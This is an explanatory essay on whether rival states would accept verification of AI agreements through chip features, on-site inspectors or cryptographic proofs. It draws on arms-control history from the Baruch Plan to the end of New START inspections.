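# Would rival states accept AI verification by chips, inspectors or cryptographic proofs?

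## What would a rival state be asked to accept?

In arms control, verification means checking whether a party to an agreement keeps its commitments without relying on its word. Since about 2023 a small group of researchers has been working out how states might do this for artificial intelligence. They start with the chips used to train AI models. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, which spend weeks or months adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights. Unlike data and software, which are easy to copy, chips have to be made, shipped, powered and cooled. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by a panel of independent scientists, gives this as a main reason to verify AI through its computing power, and adds that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

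*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show why states would want such checks. Suppose careless development of some AI system would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, or could produce a system that nobody controls. A state that takes care alone holds back its own industry and still faces the danger from its rivals' systems. It has good reason to restrain itself only if it can see the others doing the same. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes two precedents. States agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after they had solved the problem of verifying it, which took decades. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously.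 Harack and colleagues expect states to treat AI more like chemical weapons because of its potential strategic value.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concede that the United States might do without an international agreement, at least for a while, if export controls on chips and very strong security around its models preserved its lead.

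### One agreement, three ways of checking it

Two rival states might agree that no training run may exceed 10²⁶ arithmetic operations until the model has gone through agreed safety tests. The figure is illustrative. If one modern AI chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a run of that size takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which is a little over three months on 30,000 chips or about 290 days on 10,000. The host state is the one whose chips and models are examined, and the verifying state is the one that relies on the evidence. In a reciprocal agreement, each state has both roles.

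Baker and colleagues' framework implies four ways to break this rule. The host could understate the size of a declared run, declare a run accurately but skip the tests, use declared chips for a run it doesn't report, or train the model at a site it never reported.

Proposals for catching such violations use hardware, inspectors or cryptography, and usually more than one of these. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include verification features on the chips or devices beside them, and four include some cryptographic proof of training.

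Hardware verification requires the host to install verification hardware, which may be a feature of the AI chip itself. Secure boot, which some chips already have, lets a chip start only with system software that an approved party has signed. Secure boot and the chip's later reports both depend on its root of trust, usually a secret key and some fixed code. Anyone who can read the key or replace the code can forge those reports. If the root of trust is sound, the chip can issue a remote attestation, a signed statement about its identity and the software it runs, which a distant party can check.

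Shavit (2023) showed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* how this could check compliance with a rule on training. The chip's firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The host keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors pick chips at random and receive a hash of each snapshot, a short digital fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the weights. The host and verifier then securely re-run parts of the training to confirm that a declared transcript leads to that fingerprint. A snapshot that fits no transcript is evidence of an undeclared run. If an illegal run used one chip in twenty, a random sample of only 90 chips would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them, provided the logs are intact.

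The hardware can also sit outside the chip, as a tap on the network cables or a power meter. The verifying state then receives measurements or fingerprints of the traffic. Harack and colleagues think engineers could build such devices in as little as several months of focused effort, whereas a new on-chip feature would take years to spread through the world's stock of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a cluster's traffic without any processor that both sides must trust.

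Inspection would require the host state to let inspectors into its facilities. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes visits to data centres to assess their size and check the hardware, visits to chip factories to count output, and visits to developers for interviews, audits of training records and possibly reviews of code. The verifying state receives what its inspectors see and hear, along with copies of whatever the host lets them take away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as deployable now and as the method with the strongest precedent, though labour-intensive and unable to monitor a site continuously. Inspectors also cannot see whether chips are training a forbidden model or a permitted one, and Wasil and colleagues think they would probably need chips with activity logs to tell the difference.

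Under a cryptographic scheme, the host first publishes commitments, short values that fix a piece of data without revealing it, so that the host cannot later substitute another model or dataset. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For the agreement above, the statement might be that the committed code, run on the committed data, produced the committed model in fewer than 10²⁶ operations, or that the committed model passed the agreed tests. The verifying state checks the commitments and the proof on its own computers. In 2023 Shavit judged that such proofs would take far too much computation for the largest training runs. A less demanding variant, which Harack and colleagues favour, keeps the commitments but replaces the proof with a jointly guarded data centre, where the host reveals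 the committed data to an agreed program and only the program's result leaves the building.

The verifying state can combine all this evidence in a single calculation, which specialists call compute accounting. A host with 50,000 declared chips has 5 million chip-days available over 100 days. Once the verifying state has confirmed what the chips did for 2.2 million of them, the remaining 2.8 million are too few for a run of 10²⁶ operations in that period.

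The calculation above covers only declared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider undeclared compute, meaning chips or computations that the host has not reported, the first part of the problem to become intractable as violations require less computing power. They report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 chips of Nvidia's H100 class, but may miss smaller ones. By the same calculation, a hidden site of that size would need most of a year to reach the threshold, but several such sites could share the work. Using public sources, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres accounts for the location of only 15 per cent.

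### Why more openness can make a deal impossible

The main theory of why states refuse such arrangements is the transparency–security trade-off, from the political scientists Coe and Vaynman. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) argues that states refuse inspections because of the other information a rival would pick up. This is meant to explain why states keep up expensive arms races when both sides should prefer a deal that leaves them equally strong and richer. The paper finds the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can always dispel that fear by letting its rival look around.

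In this model, one state might arm while another watches. For a deal to work, the watched state must be open enough that cheating would probably be detected, but closed enough that the watching state gains more from keeping the deal than from using what it has seen to attack or to arm itself more effectively. If the watching state needs more openness than the watched state can safely allow, no deal is possible, however much both would save.

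Suppose, for illustration, that a host gains 30 units from an undetected illegal training run and loses 10 if the verifying state catches it. The host no longer expects to gain from cheating once the chance of detection reaches 75 per cent. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 20 units to the verifying state, so it will break the agreement if the secrets it has gathered are worth more.

| Access | Chance of detection | Value of other secrets exposed: commercial site | Value of other secrets exposed: site shared with the military |
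|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Scheduled visits, unrelated equipment covered | 80% | 5 | 35 |
| Visits anywhere, at any time | 95% | 25 | 60 |

Scheduled visits work at the commercial site because they are likely enough to detect cheating and the leak is tolerable. Unlimited visits would ruin the deal there. No option works at the shared site, because the only safe one is too weak to deter cheating. The two columns have the same rule and inspectors and differ only in the secrets nearby.

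The model implies that if monitoring revealed only compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the violation. This is the theoretical case for zero-knowledge proofs and for devices that report only whether a state is complying. The Americans devised a low-tech version during the talks that led to the 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated the superpowers' land-based intermediate-range missiles. It was a sensor for a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

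By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, a capability that closely resembles its civilian counterpart needs more intrusive checks, and AI training fits that description very well. Much of this training takes place at commercial sites with few military secrets nearby, so inspections there would put fewer of those secrets at risk. But the model itself is worth stealing, and an inspector could take it by copying its weights, which is not possible with a missile. Harack and colleagues also expect armed forces that depend on AI chips to resist telling a rival where all the chips are.

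Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars and the Cold War superpowers, and found a severe trade-off at some point in each. These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem is common. But three chosen cases cannot show how often the trade-off was the deciding obstacle, and earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), domestic politics can also make arms control between adversaries possible, when leadership changes or social unrest create uncertainty.

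### What a government would ask, and what its answer would mean

A state considering any of these schemes faces the same four questions: whether the scheme would leak its secrets, whether it would give others control over its systems, whether the other side could fake the evidence, and whether the burdens would be equal. These questions are used here to organize the evidence in this section and don't come from any treaty or government.

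Control is a separate concern from leakage, because a chip that reports nothing except compliance might still shut down on a foreign command. A rival state would fear a backdoor, a hidden way for someone other than the owner to read, control or disable a system. Some of the control would not be hidden. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include kill switches, and Baker and colleagues note that with secure boot, the chip's vendor is typically the party that approves the software. It is hard to reassure a state that a chip has no backdoor because, according to Harack and colleagues, nobody can examine the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it.

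The verifying state worries about forgery. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a chip that attests to its own location. A host that extracts the chip's private key can make the chip appear to be anywhere. Confidential computing is a hardware feature that lets two parties run agreed code on private data and see only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that it is probably not secure against every attack a state could mount.

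The same clause can burden two states very differently. During the Cold War, American officials believed that Moscow could already learn from the openness of American society much of what Washington would need inspectors to learn about the Soviet Union, so they pressed for inspections and the Soviet Union resisted. With AI, one side's companies may design the chips that both sides rely on for evidence. The technical literature offers little help on this point. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, explicitly exclude legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions from their analysis.

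"Accept" can mean that a government signs an agreement, that data-centre operators, company engineers and security services cooperate once the inspectors or devices arrive, or that the verifying state believes the results. Each can happen without the others, as Iraq shows. UN inspectors worked there after the Gulf War, but Iraqi officials obstructed visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which protected Saddam personally as well as concealing weapons programmes. The officials had reason to be alarmed, because the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but senior American officials read the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

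A rival state may be even harder to convince when the evidence comes from a device. Experts cited by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagree about whether hardware could support verification between states. The most optimistic estimate is that reaching production at scale would take two years and cost tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic is that it is impossible.

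## Why have states refused inspectors, and what changed their minds?

For four decades the Soviet Union kept foreign inspectors away from its most important weapons, but in 1987 it signed a treaty that opened its missile bases and a missile factory to American teams. It may have refused earlier because it sincerely feared that inspectors would find its secrets, in which case a better-designed inspection might have met the objection. Or the objection may have been a pretext, which Soviet leaders dropped once they wanted an agreement for other reasons. The difference matters for AI because engineers can do a good deal to address a sincere objection but almost nothing about a pretext.

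### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed putting atomic energy under an international body. Its inspectors would have had unlimited access to atomic facilities, according to the Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections*, and the body would have owned and controlled the world's fissionable material. Most of the plan came from an earlier American report. OSTI's *International Control* recounts that Baruch's one major change was to add punishments for violators that no Security Council member could veto.

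Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan for a convention banning atomic weapons. He opposed Baruch's plan on grounds of sovereignty. According to a July 1946 press report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, he argued that an independent control agency could not be reconciled with the UN Charter. According to another Papers Past report from that month, *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

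The Baruch Plan threatened Soviet sovereignty, because Moscow would have given up its veto and the ownership of its own uranium while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. But Soviet cables show that the details of inspection mattered little to Stalin. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes how foreign minister Molotov reported in November 1946 that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for its silence on international control. Molotov suggested calling for permanent control with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. Stalin approved this two days later. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, which no redesign of Baruch's inspectorate could have persuaded him to abandon. Gromyko said forty years afterwards that Stalin would certainly not have given it up.

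In 1948 Jacob Malik, the Soviet representative at the UN, argued that if the Soviet Union disclosed everything first, other states could learn what they wanted and then find an excuse to drop disarmament. For years afterwards, Soviet governments said that inspectors could watch weapons being destroyed but not look at the weapons a country kept.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. Underground tests were hard to verify because a small explosion could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. Experts from both blocs had met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 control posts would detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide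 when a suspicious tremor called for an inspection. The Soviet Union wanted mostly local staff and, at first, a veto over every inspection.

The argument then narrowed to the number of inspections. The offers below come from Burr and Montford, TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* (the State Department's own history of the talks), and a press report, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

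| Date | Inspections a year the West wanted | Inspections a year Moscow would accept |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | about 20 | none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | reportedly 30 over seven years, or just over 4 a year | 2 or 3, with hints of withdrawal |
| July 1963 | inspection still required, number not discussed | none |

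The figure of 20 came from the idea of sampling a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. If ten of those 100 were illegal tests and inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would have a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven visits a 53 per cent chance. Real inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious sites and done better. The two numbers were therefore not equivalent, but neither followed from seismology. In *Proving the Negative*, an article on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, Daley (2026) calls each one a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

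A misunderstanding made the gap harder to close. After two informal conversations in 1962, held without an interpreter, Soviet officials believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean would accept two to four inspections. Dean maintained that the figure had been eight to ten. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting the lower figure, but Kennedy rejected it. A Soviet official told the American editor Norman Cousins that the leadership felt hoodwinked, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*.

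Even agreeing on the number of inspections would not have been enough. Kennedy was willing to consider six, or even five, if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work, but they never did. Washington would have learned little from inspecting only a spot the host had picked, while an inspection over a wide area might have given the CIA a lot of useful intelligence.

Khrushchev said he objected to inspectors because they would spy. When the American envoy Averell Harriman assured him in Moscow on 15 July 1963 that they would not, Khrushchev compared the Americans to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room, but Khrushchev replied that the cat would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head, Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. Khrushchev's fear had some basis, since Eisenhower had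 seen inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society to outside observers.

A year earlier the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, had cabled that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate Soviet missiles, but that hiding his relative weakness was probably more important to him (Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note*). Khrushchev later confirmed this in his memoirs. His objection was therefore sincere, but it would have been very hard to design inspections that met it, because inspectors would still have seen how few missiles there were even if a cloth over each one protected its design.

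Khrushchev accepted some kinds of checks. In the same meeting with Harriman, he refused even one test-ban inspection but agreed to "black boxes", automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil. Kennedy had earlier told him that American scientists would need many more than the two or three on offer. To guard against surprise attack, Khrushchev also said he would admit Western inspectors to railway junctions, airfields and ports, but not missile bases, if Soviet inspectors could visit such places in the West. He may have expected the West to refuse, but his choices are consistent with guarding particular secrets.

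In Washington, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing to preserve American superiority, and their opposition in Senate hearings would have defeated a treaty. Conservative Republicans demanded an ironclad verification system. A ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water avoided these objections, because each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. It also dealt with radioactive fallout, which alarmed the public most. The three governments signed it on 5 August 1963, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Both superpowers continued testing underground. An AI agreement could likewise cover only the data centres that satellites can find.

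### The Soviet reversal

During the 1960s, satellites began to do much of the work that Washington had wanted inspectors to do. Satellites, signals intelligence and other methods that need no cooperation from the other side are called national technical means. President Johnson told Moscow that the United States would place "maximum reliance" on them, and the two sides negotiated limits on long-range missiles through the 1970s without asking for inspectors.

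Mikhail Gorbachev went much further. In January 1986 he declared that verification was no problem for the Soviet Union, and in April 1987 he called for inspections of the missiles each side would keep, at test ranges, factories and military bases, including bases in third countries. This abandoned the position Malik had stated in 1948. Soviet negotiators were soon proposing inspections the United States would not accept. The INF Treaty, which covered missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, followed in December 1987.

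American inspectors first checked the Soviet declaration of what it had. They had 60 days to visit 133 facilities, according to an official of the US inspection agency in the National Academies' *Challenges for the 1990s*. Other teams watched the missiles being destroyed. For short-notice visits, the host had nine hours to bring a team of up to ten people to the site, where they could stay for 24 hours, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. Each side could make 20 such visits a year at first, then 15, then 10. Inspectors also permanently monitored one plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

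The Americans X-rayed missile canisters as they left the Votkinsk factory, because the banned SS-20 missile had the same first stage as the SS-25, which the treaty permitted, and inspectors had to tell the two apart. By 2001 the two sides had carried out 1,391 inspections, 851 by the United States and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successors, according to the Acronym Institute. The Arms Control Association gives 851 as the total, which appears to be the American share alone.

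The Arms Control Association's history credits Gorbachev, and the timing supports this, since he had taken office only in 1985. Economic strain, another common explanation, can't be sufficient. Khrushchev refused inspectors even though he complained to Harriman about the burden of military spending and Thompson thought the Soviet economic plan depended on disarmament. Reciprocity made the terms easier to defend at home, although the test-ban inspections would also have been reciprocal.

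Military interest explains more of the Soviet change of mind. Khrushchev had been hiding an inferior arsenal, but by the 1980s it was comparable to the American one, so inspectors had less weakness to discover. The 1987 INF Treaty also removed American Pershing II missiles from West Germany, which could reach Soviet territory within minutes. A new leader, a stagnant economy and a more secure arsenal roughly coincided, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

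The Soviet reversal is the best evidence for the view that objections to inspectors were a pretext, because the political decision came before the technical solutions. But the negotiators still needed those solutions. Without a way to distinguish the SS-20 from the SS-25, even a willing Soviet government could not have shown that it was complying.

States can also lose the political will to accept inspection. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* (1985) pointed out that détente can turn into confrontation almost overnight, whereas a technical problem stays solved. Inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, have since ended. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, finds that nearly 40 per cent of all arms control agreements have no oversight and that independent inspection has declined for thirty years.

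### Covering the equipment

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 had to cover an industry in which ordinary factories handle chemicals that can also make weapons. Routine inspections apply to the sites that members declare. For any other site, a member can demand a challenge inspection, which the host has no right to refuse. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, limits these inspections to inspectors specially designated for them.

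The accusing state sends its request to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), naming the site and the suspected breach. The Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which it can do only if a three-quarters majority finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. If the inspection goes ahead, the host learns the location only hours before the team lands. The host can propose a different perimeter around the site and negotiate over it, but inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving in the meantime, and the host must let them in within days.

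Inside the perimeter, the inspectors work under managed access, which lets the host conceal or withhold anything unrelated to the agreement. The host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present. It may also ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing all of them. Where the host withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to show compliance by other means. The inspectors then report their findings, and the Executive Council considers whether the host broke the convention and whether the accuser abused the procedure.

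This is the most developed attempt to design inspections around a sincere objection, but nobody knows whether it would work between rivals. By 2021, 24 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no member had requested a challenge inspection. The United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting one. Governments may avoid making requests because they would have to reveal some of their intelligence, or because they expect a request in return. Routine inspections have been used far more, with over 1,300 visits in more than 50 countries by about 2004.

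The procedure would also need to change for AI, because inspectors would visit a data centre to examine the computers themselves. In a chemical plant, the host can switch off its computers and inspectors lose little evidence.

### What the cat did in Iraq

The best evidence for Khrushchev's suspicion comes from UNSCOM, the UN commission that ran the inspections in Iraq. By early 1999 the Clinton administration had confirmed installing equipment in Iraq to intercept the Iraqi security services' coded radio messages. That March the *Washington Post* reported a second operation. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, American technicians who installed and ran monitoring equipment had hidden antennas in it, reportedly without UNSCOM's knowledge. The antennas picked up microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their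 units that had nothing to do with UNSCOM's mandate.

The story relied on unnamed officials and documents. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reported that a White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence and said that everything it did was to support UNSCOM, but would not say whether this had been kept from UNSCOM. The administration had already confirmed one operation, which makes the second easier to believe. Even before the March report, the Arms Control Association thought that the earlier disclosures might have fatally damaged UNSCOM's credibility.

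An honest inspectorate therefore doesn't protect a host if a hostile state supplies the inspectorate's technicians and equipment. Iraq also could not retaliate in kind, as Moscow could have under the INF Treaty, because it had no inspectors in the United States. AI verification schemes that replace inspectors with devices would not remove the problem, since the antennas in Iraq were inside a device that Iraq had reason to think it understood.

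### Where AI differs from missiles

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, applies this history to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and allow the other to monitor it. To check compliance, a monitor might ask about chip inventories, connections between chips and network traffic. The answers would also show how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

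Daley thinks better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because the same software that finds a forbidden run can extract other secrets from harmless-looking reports. An analyst who combined a series of bare compliance statements with power use, hiring and satellite images might work out the timing of a laboratory's experiments. The host also has to worry about what future tools will find in stored data.

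Daley also warns about who decides whether verification is good enough. Opponents of a full test ban pointed out that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The effect was real, but its practical use depended on geology, construction and containment, and the opponents assumed the best conditions for cheating. Daley expects similar arguments over how large a hidden training run an AI agreement must be able to detect.

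These problems could reinforce each other. A host that fears spying releases less data, which makes its rival less certain. The rival's domestic critics then demand more intrusive checks, which makes the host more fearful. The test-ban talks only partly fit this pattern. Washington cut its demand from 20 inspections a year to about four while the Joint Chiefs and their Senate allies were still hostile, so a government can lower its standard if it wants the agreement enough.

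Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that monitors should receive the evidence of compliance separately from everything else, and the host should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. Daley concedes that nobody has shown this can be done against a hostile state. He also wants experts from both sides to test monitoring methods before their governments take positions. Scientists did this for the later comprehensive test ban, but it took two decades, and Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds.

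Daley calls the analogy with arms control "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. A state that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to accept either, and better monitoring would not change that. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, rejects the analogy more broadly. It argues that arms control counts and caps weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability and states compete over chips, factories, talent and energy.

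That criticism is strongest against a limit on what AI systems can do, since a rule on large training runs needs only compute accounting. But counting chips reveals less than counting missiles. A tape measure or an X-ray could show which missile was in a canister, but physical measurement can't show what an AI model will do, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out.

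A fixed computing limit can also allow more capable models over time. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, then after three years a run just under a limit of 10²⁶ operations would produce a model that once took nearly 8 × 10²⁶. Some newer models also gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, with no new training run to declare.

Timing is another difference. The INF parties destroyed 2,692 missiles, and a missile that inspectors had seen destroyed could not be used again. A monitor who discovers a forbidden training run after it has finished may find that the developer has already copied the model elsewhere. Daley therefore wants checks during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious runs, and penalties that the parties have agreed in advance.

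## What does the end of New START inspections show?

The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear bases for nine years after New START took effect in February 2011. The inspections stopped in March 2020 and never resumed, although the treaty ran until February 2026. They ended because the two governments no longer consented to them, while the treaty's counting methods still worked.

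### How the treaty's checks worked together

New START allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed warheads on up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Twice a year, each side sent the other a database with its totals and the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Between updates, each side notified the other when a weapon changed status or location, for example when a missile went into storage. Every long-range missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier, which made it harder to hide extra ones.

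Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons (Type One) and eight at sites with only non-deployed weapons (Type Two). According to the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), at the start of a Type One inspection the host declared how many warheads were on each deployed missile at the base. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than the host declared, inspectors choosing ten missiles at random would have had a 65 per cent chance of picking at least one of them.

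START I, the 1991 treaty on which these rules drew, allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that a Type One visit combined two of the older kinds of inspection, and that Russia had fewer sites left to inspect. Under the quota, the two sides could conduct up to 324 inspections between them in the nine full treaty years before the pandemic.

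### From a pandemic to an expired treaty

Inspections paused in March 2020 because of COVID-19, but data updates and notifications continued. By June 2022 the United States was ready to receive Russian inspectors again, according to the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). That August, Washington gave notice that it intended to inspect a Russian site. Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said this notice "worked as the trigger" for Russia's refusal to allow inspections, as JURIST's *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US* (2022) reported. Russia invoked a treaty clause for exceptional cases and described the exemption as temporary.

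On 21 February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation altogether. When the suspension took effect a week later, Russia stopped sending data and notifications. It promised to stay within the treaty's limits and to keep announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and, in response, withheld its own database in March. In June it also began withholding notifications and flight-test data, and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. It described these steps as reversible.

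The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that Putin offered in September 2025 to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, but without verification. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reported that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply. Trump called for a new and better treaty instead. Six days later, Russian officials said that Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).

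Nothing has replaced the inspections or the data exchange. In August 2026 a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the United States and Russia had no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the nuclear powers have had a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results, and that negotiations on a new treaty have still not begun.

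### Which of Russia's reasons concerned the inspections?

Russia's first reason for halting inspections was that its inspectors had trouble traveling to the United States. In its *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022), the Russian Foreign Ministry complained that sanctions had ended normal flights there, that American allies had closed their airspace to Russian inspectors' aircraft, and that transit countries had tightened their visa rules. American inspectors faced none of these obstacles. The ministry also cited the risk of COVID-19, which applied to both sides.

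These objections concern the inspections themselves, and the two governments could have met them with guaranteed flight routes and visas. But how much they mattered is doubtful. Putin said in the February 2023 speech, published by the Kremlin (2023), that Washington had ignored or rejected repeated Russian requests to inspect. The State Department replied that Russia had not given notice of a single inspection since 25 February 2020. Both can be true only if Russia raised the matter without filing a formal notice. Travel problems also can't explain why Russia later withheld databases, since delivering them required no travel.

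By 2023 Russia was also citing attacks on its strategic bases. Putin said that Ukraine had tried to strike bomber bases using drones that NATO specialists had helped to equip, and that letting NATO countries inspect such sites "simply sounds insane". This is partly an objection to inspections because, in Coe and Vaynman's terms, the war had raised the value of whatever else an inspector might see at a base, even though the rules for the visit hadn't changed. Notifications of where weapons were could also have helped an attacker, but Russia withheld national totals too, which could not have. The August 2022 statement did not mention attacks on bases, so the attacks probably don't explain the original refusal.

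Russia also tied the suspension to the war in Ukraine. Russian officials argued that they could not carry on as usual with a country that openly sought Russia's "strategic defeat". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported Ryabkov as saying that the suspension would last at least until Washington abandoned its hostile policy, above all on Ukraine. Putin also wanted British and French nuclear weapons taken into account. No change to the inspections could have met these demands. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, offered to discuss strategic arms "irrespective of anything else going on", but Moscow no longer accepted separating arms control from other disputes.

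In an older complaint about verification, the Russian Foreign Ministry said the United States had removed more than 100 launchers and bombers from the count by converting or renaming them, without letting Russia reliably check the conversions. Better procedures might have settled this complaint, but Russia had tolerated the problem for years, so it does not explain the timing.

The order of events suggests that remote methods are less vulnerable than visits to practical obstacles. The data exchange outlasted the inspections by almost three years, continuing through a pandemic and the first year of sanctions over Ukraine, but it ended within days of a political decision. An AI agreement that relied on attestations or proofs would avoid disputes over flights and visas, but a host could still stop sending the data, for example in anger over new chip export controls.

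### Other inspections that ended

New START was the last of several arrangements to fail. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, although that treaty's inspections had already ended on schedule in 2001. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, but the United States left it in 2020 and Russia left in 2021. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe provided for inspections of tanks, artillery and aircraft. Russia stopped taking part in it in 2007 and formally withdrew in 2023, and NATO members then suspended their participation.

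Iran still has a legal duty to admit inspectors, but their access has mostly ended. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has not been able to visit the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Before the attack, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. The agency should normally check this material every month. The United States, Britain, France and Germany complain that the agency has "lost continuity of knowledge" of the stock, meaning that it no longer has an unbroken record of where the material is (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

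Iran told the IAEA in November 2026 that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme and asked the agency to protect what it learned. One enrichment plant, at Isfahan, has never been inspected. Inspectors were due there on the day the bombing began, and the agency still does not know the plant's exact location. IAEA director Rafael Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), but inspectors cannot enter without Iran's consent.

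Inspections continue at one Iranian site, the Bushehr nuclear power plant, where IAEA inspectors spent 12 to 15 September 2026. The bombing had not damaged the plant, which runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent. Iran probably has little to lose by admitting inspectors there, and their visits can't locate the missing uranium. Some commercial data centres might likewise stay open to inspectors after a political break, but a host could keep only its least important ones open.

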